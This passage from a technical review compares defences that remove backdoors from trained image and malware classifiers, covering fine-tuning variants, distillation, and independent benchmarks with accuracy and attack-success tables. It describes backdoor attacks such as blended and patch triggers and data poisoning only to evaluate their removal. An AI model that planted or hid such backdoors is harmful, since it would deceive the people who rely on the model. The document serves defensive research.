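| Shared | Ordinary | 37.2 / 0.3 | 38.4 / 1.8 | 36.7 / 0.2 |
| Ordinary | SAU's | 53.1 / 28.6 | 53.2 / 69.2 | 52.6 / 68.7 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.7 / 2.5 | 46.4 / 38.0 | 46.7 / 13.7 |

Ordinary adversarial training, in the last row, nearly removed the patch but left Blended working 38% of the time. So ordinary adversarial examples of a backdoored model overlap with its backdoor, but not reliably enough to clean the model. Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE), a 2023 method, builds on the observation that these examples activate many of the same neurons as triggered images. Choosing shared disturbances made the overlap much more reliable, whichever training step followed.

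A defender has no such table for their own model. The stand-in trigger fails after unlearning because the defender trained the model to resist it, so its failure is little evidence that the real trigger will fail too. Arazzi and Nocera suggest repairing each suspected class in turn and keeping the repair that sharply reduces attack success. In one test, repairing the true target class cut attack success by 54 points, while repairing any of three decoy classes had no effect. But a defender without the real trigger can't measure that drop directly.

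The defender can check the repair by searching the model again. If the search finds another small change that works on most images, as with the nine white squares, the repair is incomplete. If it finds nothing, the model has no obvious weakness of the kind and size that the search covers. That assurance would not have helped against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU can search more widely, using a large limit on δ, with no noticeable effect on clean accuracy. But when a method uses a separate disturbance for each image, a wider search also includes more changes that would fool any classifier, and training against too many of these lowers accuracy.

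## Retraining the whole model on clean data

The third family of methods relies on retraining alone. Neural networks tend to forget behavior that their current training data doesn't exercise, and clean images don't trigger the backdoor. Further training on clean images should therefore overwrite the backdoor, wherever it is in the network, if the weights move far enough. Dunnett and colleagues also class I-BAU and SAU as fine-tuning because both methods adjust the whole network.

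### Why plain fine-tuning barely moves the weights

Fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy error, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right class. The gradient of this error with respect to the right class's score is p − 1. For a clean image that the model already classifies with a probability of 0.999, the gradient is only −0.001. For an image with a stand-in trigger, a backdoored model might give the right class a probability of 0.001, and the gradient would be −0.999, about a thousand times as large. A defender who has only clean images gets only the small gradients.

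In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) planted a Blended backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model by poisoning 10% of its training data. They then fine-tuned the model for 100 passes through a clean set 5% the size of the training data. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. The channels that responded most to the trigger had no larger gradients than the rest, so fine-tuning did not act more strongly on the backdoor than on the rest of the layer.

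To find out whether the weights had moved in the wrong direction or merely not far enough, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned models with four different backdoors. They used all the clean images they had, to rule out a shortage of data. They then followed a straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t·(θ₁ − θ₀)

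θ₀ is the original model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one, and t = 2 is twice as far from θ₀ as θ₁ is, in the same direction. At t = 1, most of the backdoors still worked, but the patch did not. Between t = 1 and t = 2, attack success dropped sharply while the error on clean images hardly rose, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in the right direction but not far enough.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that training left the original weights at a minimum of the backdoor's own error, which is the model's error on triggered images when the target class counts as the right answer. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for small movements the error rises by about:

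(t²/2)·uᵀHu, where u = θ₁ − θ₀

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the error curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the rise in error. But a minimum guarantees only that uᵀHu isn't negative. If it is zero, the backdoor survives the move. Training also minimised the error on clean images, so by the same argument, normal accuracy should also fall with distance. The argument doesn't explain why the backdoor should go first.

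Moving the weights far from their original values can't be enough by itself to remove a backdoor. Swapping two channels in a layer, along with all their connections, can change the weights a great deal without changing any output, including the response to the trigger. The hope is that training only on clean images won't rebuild the backdoor, because nothing in that training favors the response to the trigger.

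### Training against disturbed weights

Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, gets a larger gradient by computing it somewhere else. It borrows sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique developed to help networks do better on new data. Like ANP, FT-SAM looks for the disturbance to the weights that raises the clean error most, but it then retrains the weights to withstand the disturbance instead of pruning them:

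min over w of { max over ε of L(w + ε) }, subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ

The disturbance ε applies to the weights w, and ρ limits its size. T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight, so the limit allows large weights to change more than small ones. For each batch of images, the method first computes the ordinary gradient g and approximates the worst disturbance, then updates the weights with the gradient at the disturbed point:

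ε = ρ·T²g / ‖Tg‖₂

w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Even if the model fits the clean images almost perfectly at w, it fits them less well at w + ε, so the second gradient has more to work with.

The matrix T directs more of the disturbance to larger weights. If two weights have the same gradient and one is four times as large as the other, it receives sixteen times the disturbance. Zhu and colleagues wanted this because they had found that neurons with large weights tended to respond most to the trigger.

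With 5% clean data on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced average attack success across ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%. Average accuracy rose slightly under both. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 1.2% but lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%. Plain fine-tuning left attack success at 41.8% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. With only 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, FT-SAM kept the success rate of every attack below 5%.

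Zhu and colleagues also tried both kinds of fine-tuning on networks that ANP had already pruned. For LF, the attack with a smooth trigger, pruning alone left attack success at 26%. Plain fine-tuning after pruning raised it to 63%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 4%. Plain fine-tuning can evidently undo some of the benefit of pruning, even though it uses only clean images.

### Pushing the last layer away from its old values

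*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared retraining the whole network with retraining only the final layer, which computes the class scores, while varying how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, both methods worked when the attacker had poisoned 10% or more, and retraining only the final layer brought the success rate of all four attacks below 5%. Both failed at 1% and 0.5%, where average attack success was 90% before cleaning, 91% after retraining the final layer and 74% after retraining the whole network.

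A backdoor learned from fewer examples is harder to remove, and plots of the features suggest why. In a model that had seen many triggered images, these formed their own cluster, so the last layer could stop assigning that cluster to the target class without affecting anything else. In a model that had seen few, the triggered images were mixed in with real members of the target class, so no change to the last layer could separate them, and the earlier layers had to change.

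Two experiments tested this idea. In one, the researchers gave the last layer random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network, so that the features had to adapt to the new layer. Average attack success at the low poisoning rates fell to 15%, but accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. In the other, they trained the random last layer together with the rest of the network. Accuracy was higher, at 93.6%, but attack success was still 53%, apparently because the features didn't have to change as much.

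Feature Shift Tuning (FST) combines the two. It starts with a random last layer, trains the whole network, and penalises the new layer for resembling the old one:

min over θ, w of { L(θ, w) + α·⟨w, w₀⟩ }, subject to ‖w‖₂ = ‖w₀‖₂

Here w is the last layer's weights, w₀ is their original values, and θ is the rest of the network. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the sum of the products of matching weights. It is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions. Without the constraint on the length of w, training could keep lowering the penalty just by making the weights larger. ULRL, the method that flags suspicious final-layer neurons, applies a similar penalty to those neurons only.

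Min and colleagues tested FST mainly on models with low poisoning rates (0.3% to 5%). With 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and ten passes through them, FST lowered average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. SAM fine-tuning left attack success at 22% on the same models, but the researchers used their own simplified version because Zhu and colleagues hadn't yet released their code. FST still kept attack success below 2% with 50 images. It reduced accuracy more on a large pretrained network, from 85.2% to 79.7% on Tiny ImageNet. FST failed on VGG19, whose classifier has more than one layer, until the researchers applied it to all of those layers.

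Wei and colleagues' Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) makes distance the explicit goal. In its ideal form, the defender looks for the weights furthest from the original ones that still keep the clean error below a limit. A network that strays too far can overfit a small clean set, so in practice D3 trains the whole network but measures distance only in the final linear layer:

min over θ, w of { −‖w − w₀‖ + λ·max(0, L(θ, w) − τ) }

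D3 also fixes the length of w, since otherwise doubling all the weights could move the layer a long way without changing which class scores highest. The researchers set the limit τ to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the right class. Below that limit, the clean error no longer counts and the layer can keep moving.

FST and D3 turn out to push the last layer in the same direction. If w and w₀ both have length C, then:

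‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

Increasing the distance therefore means reducing the inner product that FST penalises. The methods differ in their starting point and in how they weigh the clean error against increasing the distance. Wei and colleagues did not include FST among the eight defences they used for comparison.

With 5% clean data, D3 lowered the success rate of a Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Plain fine-tuning left the same attack at 96%, and FT-SAM left it at 12%. With 2,500 computer-generated images instead of photographs, D3 kept the success rates of patch, Blended and WaNet attacks at about 1% or less. Generated images could help a defender who has trouble collecting a clean set, but they require an image generator for the right classes.

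### Taking larger steps

The simplest way to move the weights further is to raise the learning rate. Each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so a hundredfold increase in the rate makes up for a gradient that is a hundred times too small. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) found that a rate of 0.1 removed backdoors within a single pass through the data but also reduced accuracy. Small rates preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working after 100 passes.

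Super-fine-tuning alternates between high and low learning rates. For about ten passes through the clean data, the rate repeatedly climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and back. The high rates are meant to remove the network's response to the trigger, and the low rates to restore its accuracy. The peak then drops to 0.001 for the remaining passes.

The paper's title overstates its results. Plain fine-tuning was enough in one of its three settings, where the user downloads a backdoored encoder and trains it along with a new classifier for another task. In one example, a single pass of training cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%. Users often do this training anyway, so the cleaning adds no work. Plain fine-tuning also worked fairly well when the user adapted a backdoored classifier to new classes. But for a finished classifier that already does the user's task, a Blended attack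 on CIFAR-10 still worked 97.8% of the time after 100 passes of plain fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning cut this to 8.1%.

In these experiments, the defender had a clean copy of the whole training set, which is far more than most holders of a finished model have. With 20% of it, super-fine-tuning still reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4%, but with 10% the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method effective again but lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, ten times the smallest clean set on which Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM.

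Sha and colleagues also tested whether super-fine-tuning harms privacy. Retraining a model on its own training images might make it memorise them, which would help an outsider work out whether a particular image was in the training set. On a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, super-fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of the outsider's guesses from 61.8% to 56.9%.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers normally use it to compress a large network into a small one. It is attractive for removing backdoors because the teacher gives the student something to learn from besides the labels, which the backdoored model already predicts well.

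Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, works in two steps. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set. This copy becomes the teacher and doesn't change again. The defender then trains the original model, as the student, to classify the clean images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map shows where in the image a layer is most active. At each position, it adds up the squared outputs of all the layer's channels:

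A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

where Fᵢ is the output of channel i. The student minimises:

L(x, y) + β·Σₗ ‖ A(Tₗ)/‖A(Tₗ)‖₂ − A(Sₗ)/‖A(Sₗ)‖₂ ‖₂

Tₗ and Sₗ are the teacher's and student's outputs after the l-th block of layers. Dividing each map by its length leaves only its pattern to compare. For an image with two positions, a teacher's map of (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a student's map of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is 0.28. If the student's map were (8, 6), the distance would be zero.

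With 5% clean data, NAD reduced the average attack success rate across six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 37.4%. Both methods lowered accuracy by about three points. With 1% clean data, NAD reduced attack success only to 35.9%. Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. Defenders can follow this rule without knowing the trigger, but the results above don't show how well it works.

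In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticise NAD for comparing each attention map only with its counterpart. Their distillation method also makes the student reproduce the relations between a network's different attention maps. They report cutting attack success by up to 94.85% more than NAD, but that is the best result among six attacks.

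*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, by Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), uses the suspect model itself as the teacher. The student in their method, BCU, is a copy of that model with some of its weights replaced by random ones:

W_student = (1 − m) ⊙ W_teacher + m ⊙ W_random

The mask m is 1 for the weights that BCU replaces, which it chooses at random. BCU replaces 1% of the weights in the first layers, rising in steps to 27% in the deepest blocks. In the final layer it replaces 10%. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which are hard for the student to relearn, and resetting the weights in these layers did little to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

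The student then learns to match the teacher's class probabilities on clean images. With z as the scores, BCU computes:

p[k] = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities. The temperature T spreads the probabilities out. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2, which tells the student more about how the teacher ranks the wrong classes.

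BCU needs no labels because it trains on the teacher model's outputs. With 2,500 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, it cut average attack success from 97.2% to 3.7%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. The graded reset contributed little, since replacing the same share of weights in every layer gave 3.9% attack success and 91.4% accuracy.

The images can come from outside the model's classes. A picture of a traffic sign belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, but the teacher still assigns it probabilities that the student can copy. Cleaning CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 traffic sign pictures reduced average attack success to 18%, but accuracy also dropped to 83%, and the WaNet attack still succeeded 84% of the time. A varied set of 20,000 pictures from 1,000 classes gave 9.7% attack success and 92.0% accuracy.

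Attack success rose for Blended, WaNet and SIG as Pang and colleagues added more foreign images. They suspect that some pictures from the internet contain faint noise that looks like these triggers. If so, the teacher would respond to the noise as it does to a trigger, and the student would learn that response. So a defender using BCU doesn't need labels, but still needs images that don't set off the backdoor.

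### How a backdoored teacher can help

BCU's teacher has a fully working backdoor, while fine-tuning has weakened but not removed the one in NAD's teacher. The argument for BCU is that the teacher is given only images without the trigger, so the outputs the student learns from carry little information about the backdoor. The random weights also break the student's existing link between the trigger and the target class.

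NAD is harder to explain, because its student starts with the backdoor intact. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, and that attention maps pass this improvement on to the student. They say backdoor channels receive a gradient even when clean images don't activate them, because a map adds up all the channels. That can't be quite right for the squared map they use, because the derivative of |Fᵢ|² is 2Fᵢ, which is zero for a channel with zero output. The argument applies at most to backdoor channels that clean images activate a little.

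They also tried other pairings of teacher and student. When the original model taught the fine-tuned copy, attack success fell only slightly, as one would expect if the student was being pulled back towards the backdoored weights. A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% clean set had no backdoor, and using it removed most of the backdoor from the student. But this teacher was a poor classifier, and its student lost accuracy. Against a patch attack, a teacher with 61% accuracy produced a student with 4.6% attack success and 74.5% accuracy, whereas the usual arrangement gave 81.2% accuracy.

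These results may mean that the teacher doesn't have to be clean as long as it differs from the student, because the difference leaves an error to train on even after the student fits the labels. But using fine-tuned copies as both teacher and student also worked very well, and those should differ much less. Part of NAD's benefit may come from a second round of training. Li and colleagues also found that the student overfitted to the partly cleaned teacher when training went on for 20 passes, and they recommend stopping after about five.

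### Why papers disagree about plain fine-tuning

All these studies used plain fine-tuning as a baseline, with very different results. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 after this fine-tuning, in per cent. Min and colleagues' row is for models with 1% of the training data poisoned. In the label-consistent attack, a form of clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images of the target class to make them hard to recognise, then adds the trigger.

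| Test | Clean images | Patch | Blended | Input-specific | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,500 | 17.2 | 36.6 | – | 75.1 |
| Pang and colleagues | 2,500 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 97.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,500 | 1.7 | 82.2 | 65.9 | 10.8 |
| Wei and colleagues | 2,500 | 1.5 | 96.1 | 1.7 | – |
| Min and colleagues | 1,000 | 99.8 | 82.4 | – | 94.8 |

The results conflict partly because the attacks differed. Pang and colleagues blended random noise into the images, while Min and colleagues blended in the Hello Kitty picture, so "Blended" covers two different triggers. The poisoning rate probably explains most of the gap in the patch column, since Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning worked well against the same attack when 10% of the training data was poisoned.

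Adding more clean data helps less than one might expect. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, increasing the clean set from 1% to 10% of the training data lowered the Blended attack's success rate after plain fine-tuning only from 88% to 77%. Sha and colleagues used all the training data and still measured a success rate of 97.8%.

Learning rate is a better-supported explanation, because Sha and colleagues varied it alone and found that the backdoor survived 100 passes at one rate but disappeared within one pass at another. It may also explain why Min and colleagues succeeded against Blended at a 10% poisoning rate when Zhu and colleagues did not. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, while Min and colleagues tried up to 0.03 for the whole network and up to 0.7 for the last layer alone.

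Chance seems to play a part as well. Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark, network design and quantity of clean data as Wei and colleagues, yet the input-specific attack worked 66% of the time in one test and 2% in the other. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the Trojan attack still worked 99.7% of the time after plain fine-tuning with 1% clean data, 35.5% with 5%, and 99.6% with 10%. A single run can therefore make plain fine-tuning look useless or fairly good.

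None of this explains the results in the label-consistent column. Pang and colleagues suggest that the disturbances in the poisoned images make it harder for fine-tuning to link ordinary images with the target class, but Zhu and colleagues reduced a similar attack to 11% with the same number of images.

### Malware classifiers

Retraining can also be applied to classifiers whose inputs aren't images. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) applied it to classifiers that label programs as benign or malicious. The attacker wants the classifier to label malware as benign, and the trigger is a set of changes to a program's features that leaves the malware working. *PBP* studied two attacks, one whose trigger works on any malware and another, Jigsaw Puzzle, whose trigger works only on one malware family chosen by the attacker.

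They first compared a backdoored classifier with one trained on unaltered data. In each layer, they looked at the 20% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Adding the trigger to malware hardly changed these neurons' activity in the clean model but changed it considerably in the backdoored one, and the change grew from layer to layer.

A defender without the trigger can't make this comparison, so PBP approximates it. It trains a separate model on the clean data, guided by the activity statistics stored in the batch-normalisation layers, and uses it to pick out suspect neurons. It then fine-tunes the suspect classifier but reverses the gradient for those neurons:

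w ← w − η·(1 − 2m)·g

where m is 1 for a suspect neuron's weights and 0 for all others. Ordinary weights move to reduce the clean error and suspect ones move to increase it. That should also keep the gradients from fading, since the reversed steps keep creating errors for the other weights to correct. PBP is a hybrid, because it has to locate the backdoor neurons before it can retrain the network.

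Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on collections of Windows and Android programs. They report that it cut attack success from 100% to almost zero, using an amount of clean data equal to 1% of the training set.

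## How the methods compare, and how much clean data they need

Most of the figures so far come from each method's own developers, who also chose the attacks, the settings and the amount of clean data. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because these choices varied so much that comparisons between papers could be unfair or wrong. It puts attacks and defences in one code base with a shared training procedure. The expanded edition covers 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates, with results on a public leaderboard. Dunnett and colleagues note that only four of the nine defences in the first edition clean a finished model. They used much of the same code for a far larger test of cleaning alone.

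### Sixteen methods and two yardsticks

Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments. They tested 16 methods against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with three poisoning rates and four convolutional designs (ResNet, VGG, EfficientNet and MobileNet). The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and they repeated each test ten times with different random clean sets. They took the settings from BackdoorBench or the developers' papers and code. They ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10 because its search takes longer with every extra class.

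Besides ASR, they measured the share of its original accuracy that a model lost, and a recovery gap:

recovery gap = (A − R) / A

where A is clean accuracy before cleaning and R is recovery accuracy afterwards. If a model was 90% accurate and now classifies 72% of triggered images correctly, the gap is 20%. Dividing by A makes Tiny ImageNet models, which start with much lower accuracy, comparable with the others.

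The baseline was Fine-Pruning for the pruning methods and plain fine-tuning for the methods that retrain the network. The table compares each newer method with its baseline, using medians across all settings. The last column covers only the eight best-performing methods, because the main results for different amounts of data leave out the others.

| Method | Compared with its yardstick | With fewer clean images |
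|---|---|---|
| BNP | About as good | Accuracy and recovery hold steady |
| CLP | About as good, but accuracy loss varies more | Needs no images |
| ANP | About as good, but less consistent | Accuracy and recovery hold steady; ASR rises |
| Neural polarizer | Close, but better on no measure | Accuracy loss rises |
| AWM and RNP | Small accuracy loss, but high ASR | – |
| Activity ceilings | High ASR and poor recovery | – |
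| Neural Cleanse | Clearly worse ASR and recovery | – |
| FT-SAM | Lower ASR and better recovery, at some cost in accuracy | Accuracy and recovery worsen sharply |
| SAU | Lower ASR and better recovery, at some cost in accuracy | Accuracy and recovery worsen less |
| NAD | About as good | Accuracy and recovery worsen sharply |
| PBE | Similar ASR and recovery, more accuracy loss | Accuracy and recovery worsen sharply |
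| FST | Slightly lower ASR, worse recovery | – |
| I-BAU | Worse on all three measures | – |

No pruning method beat Fine-Pruning, and only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning.

Median ASR makes some of these methods look safer than they are. Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP all had a low median ASR, but each also had a long tail of cases where the backdoor survived. This helps explain the average ASR of 55% after Fine-Pruning reported in the TSBD paper, since a few complete failures raise an average much more than a median. Someone cleaning a single model can't tell whether it is one of the failures. FT-SAM and SAU did better largely because they failed less often.

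Results depended heavily on the attack. Blended and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, were the hardest to remove. Results for the simple patch attack varied widely under every leading method except FT-SAM and SAU, although it is the oldest attack and nearly every developer tests against it. As a group, triggers that change from image to image were easier to remove than fixed ones, even though they are harder to reconstruct.

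Results also depended on network design. CLP lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet, and ANP and the polarizer left a higher ASR on MobileNet. SAU was the most consistent across designs. Several of the leading methods, including FT-SAM and SAU, left a higher ASR on harder datasets. The poisoning rate made little difference except for FT-SAM, which did worse at low rates, though Wu and colleagues had found a larger effect of poisoning rate.

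Recovery was poor almost everywhere. Of the methods Dunnett and colleagues surveyed, only SAU had been tested for it by its own developers. Recovery often fell short by more than the attacks that still worked and the lost accuracy could explain, so many cleaned models must have classified triggered images as some other wrong class.

### Why newer methods gained so little

The amount of clean data is part of the explanation. Developers usually tested on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set, or 250 images per class, while Dunnett and colleagues allowed at most 100 per class. But a shortage of data can't explain the results on Tiny ImageNet, where 100 images per class is a fifth of the training set.

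Settings probably matter more. AWM, the polarizer and SAU each have three constants that balance competing aims, and their developers chose values that worked on a few benchmarks. A defender can't easily choose better ones. Dunnett and colleagues point out that clean accuracy is the only one of the three measures a defender can check after cleaning, and that setting images aside for tuning leaves fewer for cleaning.

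The comparison used BackdoorBench's default settings, which may have favored FT-SAM and SAU because both share authors with BackdoorBench. The neural polarizer also shares authors with BackdoorBench but gained nothing from the connection.

Dunnett and colleagues also attribute the uneven results to narrow evidence. Each method began with a pattern that its developers saw in some backdoored models, such as the unusually sensitive channels that CLP targets, and the results suggest that none of these patterns holds for backdoors in general. Assumptions about triggers were also unreliable. Limiting the sum of a stand-in trigger's changes should suit small patches, and limiting the sum of their squares should suit faint changes across the whole image, but neither limit reliably helped against those triggers.

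The independent results contradict some of the developers' claims. AWM and RNP were meant to improve on ANP, but ANP consistently did better than both. In its developers' tests, FST cut average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.5%, but in this comparison it was only slightly better than plain fine-tuning on ASR and worse on recovery. The claims for FT-SAM and SAU held up best, although both reduced accuracy more than their developers' CIFAR-10 results suggested.

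### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed usually tested defences under a narrow range of conditions. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical paper used three datasets, one to five attacks, and one to three kinds of network, most often a version of ResNet. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, and about 5% reported running time.

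Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network designs and keeping every defence at its default settings. About 2,800 runs finished, after more than 170 days of computing. Most of these defences work on the training data, control the training or screen inputs, so only a few of the results concern cleaning a finished model.

On MNIST, NAD kept accuracy above 90% and reduced attack success to between 10% and 18%. The table shows results on the harder datasets, averaged over attacks and network designs. Paired figures are clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), in per cent. The "no backdoor" columns give only clean accuracy.

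| Defence | CIFAR-100, no backdoor | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | ImageNet, no backdoor | ImageNet, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | – | 69.4 | – |
| NAD | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

NAD left the ImageNet models with 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Their 50% ASR probably has nothing to do with backdoors, since models without a backdoor scored the same. A ruined network that gives every image the same label has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise.

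I-BAU also reduced the ImageNet models' accuracy to nearly zero, so its low ASR there is equally meaningless. Abad and colleagues calculated how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets, and I-BAU was among the most consistent. They point out that this consistency means little when accuracy is so low.

These results show only that the methods fail on ImageNet with their default settings, and Abad and colleagues accept that tuning would probably have improved several defences. A defender who saw an accuracy of 0.1% would try again with gentler settings, but would have only clean accuracy to guide the choice. The BTI-DBF paper had also reported that I-BAU failed on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so more than one group has seen the problem.

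Meta-Sift was the only defence to do well on ImageNet, keeping about 71% accuracy with an ASR below 2%. It searches a possibly poisoned training set for a trustworthy subset, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. It also failed badly on CIFAR-100, so better handling of difficult data can't fully explain its success on ImageNet.

Repeated runs of the same test can give different results, yet many published results come from a single run. Abad and colleagues ran one patch attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each defence. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half.

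### How many clean images are enough

Papers usually state the size of the clean set as a percentage of the training data, which makes sizes hard to compare across datasets. One per cent is 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, about 13 on ImageNet and about 9 on the traffic-sign dataset.

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on CIFAR-10 with progressively smaller clean sets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

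| Clean images | Patch | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 91.3 / 95.0 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 93.2 / 99.3 |
| 2,500 | 90.2 / 1.3 | 91.1 / 3.8 | 87.2 / 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.2 / 1.3 | 88.8 / 2.5 | 88.0 / 6.8 |
| 500 | 83.0 / 2.2 | 87.7 / 5.4 | 88.7 / 2.8 |
| 50 | 67.9 / 1.4 | 74.0 / 11.6 | 66.7 / 0.3 |
| 10 | 51.4 / 14.4 | 43.5 / 0.0 | 55.0 / 12.6 |

With 50 images, SAU still removed most of the backdoor, but the model lost 19 to 27 points of accuracy. Wei and colleagues say accuracy stays high with as few as 500 images, which is a generous description for the patch, where accuracy fell by eight points.

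A newer method, described in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), shows the same pattern. Its results with 5% and 10% clean data were almost identical. With 1%, attack success was still close to zero on every dataset, but accuracy on the traffic signs fell from 94.2% to 70.2%. The paper attributes this drop to the dataset's complexity, but the small number of images per class is at least as likely a cause.

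Methods that actively attack the backdoor create their own errors to train on, and use the clean images mainly to keep the network accurate on its normal task. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which a network with millions of adjustable weights fits a few images closely and gets worse on the rest. Most pruning methods adjust far fewer values, often just one mask value per filter, and were also less affected by a shortage of data.

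Plain fine-tuning can need a great deal of clean data to remove a backdoor. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a backdoor, planted in an ImageNet model with 2,000 poisoned samples, that lets an attacker make the model assign an image to any class. To remove it completely without lowering accuracy by more than 2%, fine-tuning needed about 40% of the clean training data, or 512,466 images. A defender with that much data could consider training a new model instead.

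The defender also needs enough images to measure accuracy, which many methods use to decide when to stop. With 20 images, the smallest set that Dunnett and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one misclassified image changes measured accuracy by five points. With 500 images and a true accuracy of 90%, the measurement will usually be within about 2.6 points of the true value. Most accuracy losses that developers report are smaller than that, so a defender with a small clean set may not notice them.

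On a ten-class problem like CIFAR-10, 50 to 250 clean images per class is a reasonable target for methods that retrain the network. With ten or fewer per class, pruning is less likely than retraining to ruin accuracy, but more likely to leave the backdoor in place. Harder datasets probably need more images per class, though there is too little evidence to give a number.

Detecting a backdoor takes less data than removing one. Xiang and colleagues detected backdoors with over 80% accuracy using 10 clean images per class, and gained little from more than 25. So a defender might have enough images to learn that a model is backdoored but too few to repair it well.

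### Matching, labelling and trusting the clean set

In most tests, the clean set comes from the same collection as the training and test images. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic, and think it more reasonable to assume access to new images from the same distribution. But even a user's new photographs of road signs might not match that distribution, because the camera, weather and country could all differ from those in the training data.

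Few studies have directly tested clean images that don't match the classifier's training data. The main evidence still comes from BCU, which worked fairly well with a large, varied set of outside images but not with traffic signs alone. A close match therefore doesn't seem strictly necessary, but it is the only condition researchers have tested widely. Dunnett and colleagues left BCU out of their comparison because a fair test would have needed several outside datasets and too much computing.

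Labels are less of a problem. CLP needs no images, BNP needs only unlabelled ones to measure channel activity, and BCU trains on the suspect model's own outputs. Other methods could in principle also take their labels from the suspect model, since it classifies ordinary images well, though they would then train on its mistakes. Anyone who inspects each image to check that it is clean can label it at the same time.

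Checking the images is harder. Inspecting 1% of the web-scale dataset in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* would mean looking at more than 78,000 images, more than CIFAR-100 or the traffic-sign collection contains. Even then, the inspection could miss clean-label poisoning. Meta-Sift and T-Core search for clean examples automatically, but both start from the training data.

The best way to be sure the images are clean is to know where they came from. A user who takes the photographs knows that nobody added a trigger to them, which is a reason to prefer a small set of new photographs to a large set from the web. Both independent comparisons assume the clean set is trustworthy, so they don't measure how much harm a few triggered images in it would do.

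### What cleaning does to a model without a backdoor

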